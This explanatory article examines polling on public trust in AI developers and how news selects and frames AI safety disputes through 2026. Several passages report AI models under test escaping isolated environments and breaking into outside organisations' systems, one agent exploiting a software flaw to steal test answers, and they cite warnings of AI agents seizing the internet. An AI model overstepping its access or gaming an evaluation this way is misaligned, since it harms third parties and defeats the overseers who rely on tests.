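# Public trust in AI developers and the effect of news coverage of AI safety disputes

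## AI safety disputes and how news can affect opinion

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) developers is the willingness of ordinary people to rely on these companies without being able to check their conduct. AI developers build and release advanced general-purpose models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, several of these companies have had public disputes over safety with their founders, their staff and the US government. Few people read court filings or corporate statements, so most of what the public knows about these disputes comes from the news. Researchers study what people think of the companies and how much, if any, of that opinion is caused by the coverage.

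A safety dispute is a public conflict in which at least one side says that the safe development or use of AI is at stake. Some people in these disputes worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others worry about immediate harms that AI causes or could cause now, such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

### The disputes since 2023

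- 17 November 2023: OpenAI (2023) announces that its board has removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: OpenAI disbands its long-term safety team, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).
- February to March 2026: the Pentagon labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refuses two military uses of its model, Claude.
- April to May 2026: Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman goes to trial and fails.
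- 28 July 2026: more than 1,100 employees of AI developers publish an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".
- July to September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclose that their models entered other organisations' real systems during tests.

Altman's firing and Musk's lawsuit were leadership conflicts over who controls a company and what it is for. Safety can be hard to find in them. In its 2023 statement, the board gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason for firing him and cited OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) benefits everyone. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in descriptions of the interim chief executive's job. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit commitments. The trial opened on 27 April, according to The Mendocino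 Voice (2026), and on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. As Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the verdict did not clear OpenAI of the charge.

In its conflict with the Pentagon, Anthropic named two uses it would not allow, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*). Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the Pentagon's formal letter arrived on 4 March. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal judge in California found in the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but that in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one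 to uphold a supply chain risk designation made under a different rule.

Warnings and resignations by insiders make up most or all of the rest of the list. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI as its long-term safety team broke up, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that it was willing to delay releases for safety. The 2026 letter was milder. Its signatories want the US government to back an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but the letter asks no company to slow down at present, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

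Real disputes cross these boundaries. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI to urge their companies to resist military pressure, as TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The test incidents began as company disclosures with no opponent, then became a conflict with government. For instance, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

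### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot check, and trustworthiness is whether that party deserves the reliance. Polls can measure trust in a company, but judging its trustworthiness requires examining its test records, its security and what it did when safety cost money. People may trust a careless company because of its advertising, or have little trust in a careful one because they dislike its industry.

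More trust is not always better. People who trust a company that hides its failures are exposed to harm, and their trust reduces the pressure on the company to improve. Misplaced distrust can also do harm, since people may turn down useful tools or ignore accurate warnings. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, cites work by Busuioc and Maggetti, who reject maximum trust as a goal in itself and prefer calibrated trust. Calibrated trust depends on how vulnerable people are, whether anyone can hold the institution to account and whether it has shown that it deserves to be relied on.

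The test incidents show how a developer can risk losing public trust by looking for its own failures and publishing them, even though that is the more trustworthy course. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had never looked, or had kept quiet, the public would have had no new reason to distrust it. However, the account was Anthropic's own, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model pursue what its developers intend. Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently,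 with access to test transcripts and employees.

Flanders and Nungsari warn against treating trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators and in news organisations as interchangeable. They describe two routes to a favourable view of AI: people may trust institutions to govern it well, or may distrust human institutions so much that a machine seems a cleaner alternative. Researchers have not always made such distinctions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found the word "trust" more than a hundred times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers focused on it. They separate trust from acceptance, the willingness to use AI. Someone may use ChatGPT every day, for example, without trusting OpenAI.

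### From event to opinion

Several steps lie between an event at a company and a change in what a stranger thinks:

event → selection and framing → explanation → exposure → beliefs about AI risk → trust in the companies → policy preference

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 illustrates the steps by which news can affect opinion. Models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Editors had to decide that this was worth covering and which part of it was the story, and then someone had to explain it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), for example, drew an important technical distinction between Anthropic's models, which configuration errors had left with an open path to the internet, and OpenAI's agent, which found and exploited an unknown software flaw to get there.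 Next, people had to come across the story, and many presumably did not. Those who did may have come to see AI as more dangerous, trusted OpenAI less, or wanted stricter rules. None of these changes guarantees the next, since a reader might conclude that AI is riskier than it seemed and still think better of the company for admitting what happened.

In agenda setting, the amount of news coverage an issue gets influences its salience, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues. Salience can rise without a change in opinion. For example, if broadcasters led with escaped AI models every night for a month, more viewers might name AI among the country's biggest problems while their views on AI stayed the same.

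Framing concerns what a story is about. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes one or more of the following: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, or a remedy. OpenAI (2026) headlined its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The same day, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "secretly broke out of a secure test environment". OpenAI's headline presents the event as cooperation between two companies, while the Fortune account presents the same event as an escape by AI models.

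Coverage of the later incidents includes the remaining elements on Entman's list. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, pointed to human error as a cause in the tests of Google's model. In the letter to Meta, the senator judged such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and proposed federal rules as a remedy. Entman argued that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because people who never encounter another interpretation have little to compare with the one they were given.

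A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which aspect of an issue a message stresses. Entman's main evidence for such effects is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by the number of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, only 22 per cent chose it. Wording alone can therefore reverse a majority. The experiment is a poor guide to the size of effects from the news, though, because journalists usually stress different facts rather than reword identical options, and their readers already have opinions. Entman cautioned that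 finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or party that people use as a shortcut to form their own opinion. When President Donald Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, a supporter who had never heard of the company could adopt their view without studying the contract. Such cues may influence opinion on AI, since it has not split along party lines everywhere. Citing earlier research, Flanders and Nungsari note that people's views are more likely to align by party when parties compete over an issue or politicians send sustained signals about it.

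A messenger effect occurs when a message's influence depends on who delivers it. A warning that AI could escape human control may be more persuasive from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", than from a campaigner with no stake in the industry. It could also be less persuasive if listeners suspect that a company is advertising the power of its product.

Evidence on these steps is uneven. Nearly 60 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, 12.4 per cent on survey experiments and 3.2 per cent on analysis of the news media. Surveys describe opinion well but are weak evidence of what causes it. People who follow AI news closely differ from those who don't in age, education and many other ways, so a gap in trust between the two groups may not come from the news. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people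 to read different stories, but the setting is artificial and participants usually read a story only once. Biały and colleagues also found that the US was the most studied country, with 28.3 per cent of papers, and that AGI was almost absent from the empirical work. They finished gathering studies in March 2025, before four of the six disputes listed above.

### Reading a poll

The first thing to check in a poll is how the pollster found the respondents. For a random sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for an online panel. Pollsters weight these volunteers' answers, counting some more heavily than others, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences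 that nobody measured. This is a concern in polls about AI because people who answer online surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with the technology than other people of the same age and education.

Poll results can depend on how a question is worded. Entman cites a finding on AIDS policy: a majority of Americans backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A question about making AI companies prove their products safe and one about rules that might slow American firms against China could likewise produce different results on regulation. Entman argued that if three framings of an issue win 40, 50 and 60 per cent approval, nobody can identify the public's "real" view without first agreeing which framing is the fairest. Polls on AI also differ in what they measure. Flanders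 and Nungsari analysed a survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and the answers do not show what people think of OpenAI or Google.

Chance comes in last, and it is the only one of these problems with a tidy formula. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents giving an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95 per cent of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, p(1−p)/n is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025; its square root is about 0.0158; and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups fare worse: for 300 Republicans within the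 same poll it is about ±5.7 points.

The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance, not for slanted questions or people who refuse to answer. For an opt-in poll, it also assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. Differences between percentages are less certain than the percentages themselves. Net favourability, for example, is the percentage of respondents with a favourable view of a company minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. If 40 per cent of 1,000 respondents are favourable and 40 per cent unfavourable, the net figure of zero has a margin of about ±5.5 points. The change between two separate polls of 1,000 people has a margin of about ±4.4 points when the shares are near one half. If trust in a company in such polls was 50 per cent before a dispute and 47 per cent after it, chance alone could account for the drop.

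## How far the public trusts AI developers

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 24 per cent of adults had a lot of trust (3 per cent) or some trust (21 per cent) in the leaders of AI companies. It found that 74 per cent had not so much trust (29 per cent) or none at all (45 per cent).

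Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that the pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, so the sample is random rather than opt-in. The simple formula gives a margin of ±2.8 points for 1,202 people. The wider published margin probably allows for weighting, which makes the sample about as informative as a smaller one of roughly 780 people. A gap of 50 points is too large to be due to chance under either margin.

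Quinnipiac University funds its polls in full and runs them from its marketing and communications office, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *About* page. The university therefore gains from publicity but has no obvious stake in the answer. The interviews took place soon after the summer's disclosures about AI models breaking into outside systems, so trust in AI companies may have been lower than usual. The published result also concerns trust in general, so one respondent may have been thinking of safety testing and another of jobs or electricity bills.

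In November, Pew Research Center asked a more specific question about a broader group, technology company leaders. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33 per cent of adults had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests. *Key finding* places these leaders below every other group in the survey, but the fuller figures in *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) put elected officials effectively level with them, at 32 per cent. Business leaders were at 38 per cent, journalists at 52 and the military at 75. Pew put the technology question to 1,754 members of a randomly recruited panel, most of them online, with a margin of error of ±2.6 points. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, name The Pew Charitable Trusts as the center's parent and primary funder.

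The nine-point gap between the two polls is too big to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that people trust AI leaders less than other technology leaders, because the polls differ in wording, answer options and method. The gap is larger at the bottom of the scale, where 22 per cent had no confidence at all in technology leaders, half the share who had no trust at all in AI leaders.

### Leaders, brands, products and scientists

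Polls on "trust in AI" can measure confidence in a company's leaders, its brand, its products or the scientists who work on the technology. The results differ so much that a writer could cite one to support almost any claim about public trust.

The public trusts AI brands more than their leaders. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses daily surveys by the American polling firm Morning Consult, which ask whether people trust a brand to do the right thing. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust (trust minus distrust) in the United States between April 2025 and April 2026. Elon Musk's xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points. Google's Gemini gained six points, and Anthropic and Apple Intelligence each gained a little over one.

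These are the American figures for March and April 2026 for the four best-known developers. The net figures come from rounded percentages.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change in net trust over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 |

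More people trusted than distrusted each of the four brands, and the share of respondents with no opinion helps explain the contrast with the Quinnipiac result. Morning Consult offers "don't know / no opinion" as an answer, and on average 58 per cent of respondents chose it, compared with about 2 per cent who gave no opinion in the Quinnipiac poll. Many people who know nothing about Anthropic may still be willing to tell an interviewer that they distrust the leaders of AI companies. Nearly three-quarters of Americans had no view of Anthropic, even though the survey closely followed its dispute with the Pentagon.

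The format of the question is only part of the explanation. Most people with an opinion of OpenAI trusted it, but people with an opinion of AI leaders distrusted them by three to one. Morning Consult's own results vary in the same way. In a separate survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May, respondents rated "AI companies" in general at −14 for using AI responsibly, even though the average AI brand had positive net trust. In that survey, 12 per cent agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28 per cent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60 per cent agreed with neither statement.

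Morning Consult sells the tracking data and advertises it in the report, so it has a commercial reason to present distrust as a problem that companies need to monitor. Its headline that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI counts as distrustful the 27 per cent who trust AI "a little". Laughlin also ranks AI tenth of 198 industries for distrust, using only people who have heard of each brand. This seems fair, since obscure brands would otherwise score low just because few people know them, but the rank makes AI look worse than the scores do. Average distrust was 25.5 per cent for AI brands, 25.8 per cent for hard seltzers and 32.2 per cent for tobacco, which ranked first.

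People trust the products more than the leaders, at least for some purposes. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation, found that half of American adults had a lot of trust (5 per cent) or some trust (45 per cent) in information from AI. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In that survey, 49 per cent of respondents thought such systems could produce reliable content, while 26 per cent disagreed. Only 29 per cent of the same respondents thought the systems were designed to operate in the public's best interest, and 42 per cent disagreed.

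Americans rate AI scientists less favourably than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked them to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 items covering credibility, prudence, lack of bias, benefit to society and self-correction. Scores ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. AI scientists scored lowest on a prudence item about whether their work has unintended consequences. They scored 2.33 on it in February 2025, against 2.85 for scientists in general. Climate scientists had scored 2.99 in 2023.

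Walter and colleagues conclude that worry about unintended consequences drives the negative view of AI science, but their data suggest that it is not the only cause. The gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger on trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.56) than on unintended consequences. The two groups were closer on competence (3.65 against 3.91) and on whether they cut corners (2.80 against 2.91). People seem to regard AI scientists as able and no more careless than other scientists, but doubt their motives and expect their work to have bad side effects. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reported that most Americans trust scientists in general to act in the public's best interests, and AI scientists appear to benefit only partly from that trust. These ratings are an imperfect guide to views of AI developers because many AI scientists work at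 universities.

| Object of trust | Main American result | Survey | Who paid for it or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 24% trust the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, 1,202 adults by phone | Quinnipiac University |
| Brands | 32% trust OpenAI; 23% distrust it | Laughlin, March–April 2026, 700 to 5,000 responses a month per brand | Morning Consult, which sells the data |
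| Products (information) | 50% trust information from AI | NORC, November 2025, 1,090 adults | NORC, from its own survey panel |
| Products (reliability and purpose) | 49% think generative AI can be reliable; 29% think its design serves the public | Eom and colleagues, October 2025, 2,519 adults online | University of Wisconsin–Madison, Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, John Templeton Foundation and Morgridge Institute |
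| Scientists | 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness | Walter and colleagues, February 2025, 1,716 adults online | Annenberg survey, University of Pennsylvania |

### Using a product while distrusting its maker

Americans are using AI more, but their trust in it has not grown. Laughlin reports that the share who use AI chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026. The share who do not trust AI at all also rose, from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026. These could be different people, with enthusiasts using AI more while everyone else grows more hostile. But there are also good reasons why a regular user might distrust the developer.

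Trust in AI has several parts, so people can find a product useful while distrusting the company that makes it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) measured trust with items on ability (whether AI's output will be accurate), benevolence (whether it will be good for most people) and integrity (whether it will be safe and secure to use). Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet mainly needs ability, and could get a working formula while thinking that the company will misuse personal data or release models too early. The paper combined the items into a single index, which hides this kind of split. A person who rates AI high on ability and low on integrity gets the same middling score as someone who has no strong feelings about either.

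*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in the AI industry separately from trust in the technology. The researchers measured trust in the industry by asking people how much they trust the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. They measured trust in the technology by asking how much people trust chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

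People can also check a product in ways that they cannot check a company. A cook can quickly find out whether a chatbot's recipe works, but not whether the developer tested its latest model properly or ignored a warning from its staff. If trust is a willingness to rely on what one cannot check, much everyday use of AI requires little trust. Morning Consult's respondents rated themselves at +16 for using AI responsibly, 30 points above AI companies, so many of them may be relying more on their own judgement than on the developer's.

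Eom and colleagues found that 49 per cent of Americans consider AI highly risky for society, but only 24 per cent consider it highly risky for them personally. Someone who sees a high risk to society but not to themselves has little reason to stop using AI, since one person's refusal would do almost nothing to reduce the risk to society. Others may have little choice because their employer chose the software. NORC found that 23 per cent of adults use AI daily at work.

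Morning Consult's figures for ChatGPT and OpenAI come close to a direct comparison of a product with its maker. In the United States, ChatGPT had net trust of +18, about twice OpenAI's. This is only weak evidence that people like the product better than the company, because more people probably have an opinion of ChatGPT than of OpenAI. That alone would raise ChatGPT's net figure, even if the ratio of trust to distrust were the same for both.

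Young adults use AI heavily but have relatively little trust in the companies that make it. In NORC's data, adults under 30 used AI the most, with 73 per cent using it at least occasionally in their personal lives, and 55 per cent of them trusted its information, slightly above average. In Morning Consult's data, Generation Z had the lowest net trust in AI brands of any generation, at +4.1, compared with +17.7 for millennials. The age groups don't match exactly, and Laughlin notes that Generation Z tends to be less trusting of brands in general.

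### What predicts trust

Within a single survey, the people who use AI most usually trust it most. In NORC's survey, 80 per cent of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 56 per cent of occasional users and 20 per cent of people who had never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. That may be true, but trust was also higher among richer and better-educated people, many of whom use AI more.

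Researchers use regression to deal with such overlaps. It estimates how much people who differ on one measure also differ on a second, when they are alike in the other traits included in the analysis. The result is often given as a standardised coefficient, written β. A β of 0.3 means that people one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on the first measure are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations higher on the second.

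*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) analyzes data from 934 people. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, employment, urban or rural residence and years online, people with more trust in generative AI used it more often (β = 0.31) and for a wider range of things (β = 0.18). Trust was much more strongly linked to how well people thought they understood AI (β = 0.69). One of the three parts of the trust scale was linked to less use after the researchers adjusted for the other two, so the positive result for overall trust does not apply to every kind of trust.

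The Chinese figure is based on people's ratings of their own understanding, and people who are comfortable with a technology may overrate how well they understand it. In *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, Li, Zheng and Xu (2025) surveyed a quota sample of 981 American adults and found that those with higher science literacy had more negative views of AI. The two studies do not contradict each other, because science literacy is not the same as knowledge of AI and the studies come from different countries. But they are evidence against the idea that public distrust is simply ignorance that better education would remove.

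Li and colleagues tested four groups of explanations for opinions of AI: trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, media use and knowledge. Trust was the strongest predictor. People who trusted AI corporations and science more had more positive opinions of AI. The study used trust to explain opinions of AI, so it does not explain why people trust AI companies. The result may also be partly circular, because someone who likes AI for other reasons is likely to think better of the firms that make it.

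People who are more trusting in general also seem to trust AI more. Biały and colleagues describe a large international comparison in which trust in institutions, support for science funding and frequent contact with science news all predicted trust in AI. They also cite a study linking trust in AI to trust in other people. In Taiwan, people with more confidence in government and corporations were more accepting of AI. If such findings hold for AI developers, a poll on OpenAI partly measures how trusting respondents are in general.

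Walter and colleagues found that the usual predictors of attitudes to science don't predict attitudes to AI well. In 2025, political ideology and media habits together accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of science in general, but only 7 per cent for AI science. Ideology alone accounted for 2 per cent of the variation for AI science, though a partisan gap in views of the companies has since opened. People who used more centrist news or social media rated AI science slightly higher. The researchers had recorded media habits in March 2023, nearly two years before the ratings, which may have weakened the link, but the link was strong for science in general despite the same delay. News habits therefore did little to predict who distrusted AI science. This doesn't rule out an effect of news coverage, because a message that reaches almost everyone could lower trust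 similarly in all audiences.

A study of university students and staff shows how little a correlation can settle about cause. In *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026), the researchers ran one regression to predict trust and another to predict use, on the same data. Current use predicted trust, with a β of 0.108. Trust predicted current use, with a β of 0.106. Both results are statistically significant, and they are compatible with at least four accounts:

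- Using AI makes people trust it.
- People who already trust AI choose to use it.
- Something else, such as a job that suits AI, increases both.
- People who have a bad experience stop using AI, so the remaining users are the satisfied ones.

The clearer people found their institution's AI policy, the more they trusted AI, and this link was about twice as strong as the one between use and trust (β = 0.223). Clarity may not cause trust either, since people who trust AI may be more inclined to read the policy. To find out whether use builds trust, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or, better, give some of them access to AI at random. The growth of AI use in the United States is a rough test. Trust fell as millions of people took up chatbots, so if use did build trust, the effect was too small to outweigh whatever else was happening.

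### Differences between countries

Net trust in ChatGPT was lower in the United States than in most of the 28 countries Laughlin compared. It was +80.4 in Nigeria, +72.5 in India and +55.5 in Brazil, but +18.0 in the United States, which placed 22nd. Britain was at +11.2, Australia at +6.7 and Canada at +3.0. In every country, more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it.

Laughlin describes distrust as almost entirely a feature of the "English-speaking developed world". This is mostly right for trends, because out of 15 countries with published trends, net trust in ChatGPT fell over the year only in the United States, Canada and Australia, though it rose by 4.6 points in Britain. It is less accurate for levels of trust, because the Netherlands (+10.0) and Sweden (+10.5) were both below Britain, and the ten European countries averaged +20.3. Language is unlikely to be the cause, since English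 is Nigeria's official language. Wealth fits the pattern better, but not perfectly, because South Korea and Saudi Arabia are rich and had net trust of +47.1 and +55.2.

Surveys collected in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* support the broad division between regions. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. Overall, 53 per cent of employees trusted it, but the figure was between 40 and 48 per cent in most North American and European countries and far higher in India, China and Nigeria. An Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025 also found that Southeast Asia was among the regions most optimistic about AI, while North America and Europe were more nervous.

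Few of these questions are about AI developers. The closest is from Ipsos, which asked whether companies that use AI will protect people's personal data. Worldwide, 48 per cent agreed, but the question covers banks and shops as well as OpenAI. Ipsos also asked whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31 per cent, against an average of 54 per cent. Japan (32 per cent) and Hungary (33 per cent) were almost as low, so distrust of government on AI does not follow the English-speaking pattern either.

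Sampling may exaggerate the differences between countries. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people, a limitation Stanford HAI notes in the Melbourne and KPMG study. That study's Nigerian sample, for instance, was disproportionately urban and educated. The differences between countries remained after the study controlled for age and education, but people who are online may also differ in other ways from people who are not. Cultures also differ in how readily people give positive answers to survey questions, and a single question about one brand cannot correct for that.

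In most countries, young adults clearly trusted ChatGPT more than older people did. In Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, more people aged 65 and over distrusted it than trusted it. In the United States, young adults were nearly as wary as older people, with net trust at +12.9 among people under 30 and +10.3 among those 65 and over. It was +26.3 among people aged 30 to 44.

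## How newsrooms select and frame AI risk

Before a safety dispute reaches an audience, journalists decide whether to cover it, whom to quote, how to frame it and what to put in the headline.

Saturday, September 12, 2026, provides examples of all these decisions. That day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Within nine hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed.

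### What makes a dispute newsworthy

Editors choose stories partly by news values, the qualities that make one event more interesting to an audience than another. The slowdown call had conflict, fame and novelty, which are all news values. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, brought conflict into a story about agreement by introducing the companies as ones that "rarely agree on anything". The novelty was less obvious, since Amodei had been warning about AI for years. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, told New York Times readers that this was among the most forceful calls for urgent action so far from the head of a leading AI company. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, reported that ABC, NBC and CBS were all leading their newscasts with AI by Monday evening.

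The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July also wanted help bringing about a slowdown, but few readers would have recognised their names. Nolan's headline identified them by how many there were and where they worked, and the article's photograph showed Donald Trump, Altman and Hassabis.

Bad news attracts readers too. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a Guardian journalist who said in 2023 that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. One pair of articles is weak evidence, but editors can see readership figures for their own stories and have a commercial reason to act on them.

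Companies influence when AI stories appear. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* describes AI coverage as following announcements, such as a new model or a new study. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that nearly 60 per cent of the articles in a 2018 British study started from an industry product, initiative or announcement. A company that announces its own failure, as OpenAI did in July, can therefore choose the day and be the first to describe what happened. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a hiring system that keeps rejecting the same kind of applicant, may never become news because no single event prompts a story.

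### Whom reporters quote

The 2018 study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, came from Nielsen's institute, the Reuters Institute at Oxford, and covers eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from academia and six times as many as from government. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, and 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Musk.

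Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, and that 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Industry's share is about twice that in the earlier study, but the two studies cover different countries and outlets and may have counted sources differently, so they do not show a rise over time. Barakat, who works for a public interest firm that focuses on the politics of technology, expects the pattern to hold at other large outlets but did not test this.

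Barakat also found that reporters called company employees "AI experts" but introduced a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". They typically cast academics and campaigners as sceptics, and one article summarised their warnings without naming any of them.

Coverage that relies heavily on industry sources can still be critical of the industry, especially in a safety dispute. Barakat classified people by where they work, so an OpenAI engineer who signs a letter about safety would presumably count as an industry voice, just as Altman would. Insiders are also often the only people who know what happened inside a company, but they usually have a financial or career interest in the outcome. Academic researchers can give a more independent view of AI's capabilities and risks, as the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* argues, yet they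 made up only about 17 per cent of sources in British AI news.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so evidence on recent sourcing comes mostly from critics. Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, complains that American reporters repeat executives' claims without context, correction or challenge. This may be true of many articles, but the complaint doesn't establish how many.

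### One event under four frames

The contest frame presents an event as a fight between people and focuses on who is winning. The full headline of The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* added that "rivals Altman and Musk" had echoed the call. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), from the entertainment news site TheWrap, put the two most famous names first and left out Amodei's.

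A business frame presents the same event in terms of money. Axios filed Berkowitz's story under business and, in the opening lines, summed up the companies' new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost".

A public-safety frame focuses on danger to the public. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* carried the subheading "AI leaders warn rapid advances could let rogue agents seize the internet". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), published a day before the business story, used a similar frame. Its summary line gave Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

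Journalists using an accountability frame examine whether powerful people have behaved responsibly and who can check them. Isaac's first sentence mentioned that an Anthropic researcher had quit days earlier over safety. The Times of Israel quoted the researcher's charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" just below its headline about rivals.

Gulf News and The Times of Israel both used copy from the news agency AFP, so much of the difference in their coverage probably came from the editors who wrote the headlines. Readers who glanced at one page would have learned that rivals had agreed, while those who glanced at the other might have remembered a threat to the internet.

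Accountability stories often take more work because the company has little reason to supply the key fact. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Semafor reported this as a safety issue. Blaze Media's *$965 billion AI giant warns we need to hit the brakes* stressed the company's valuation and asked whether China would slow down too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days before. The timing does not prove a motive, and investors might well dislike a call to pause the company's main product, but readers need to know about the filing to judge whether it matters.

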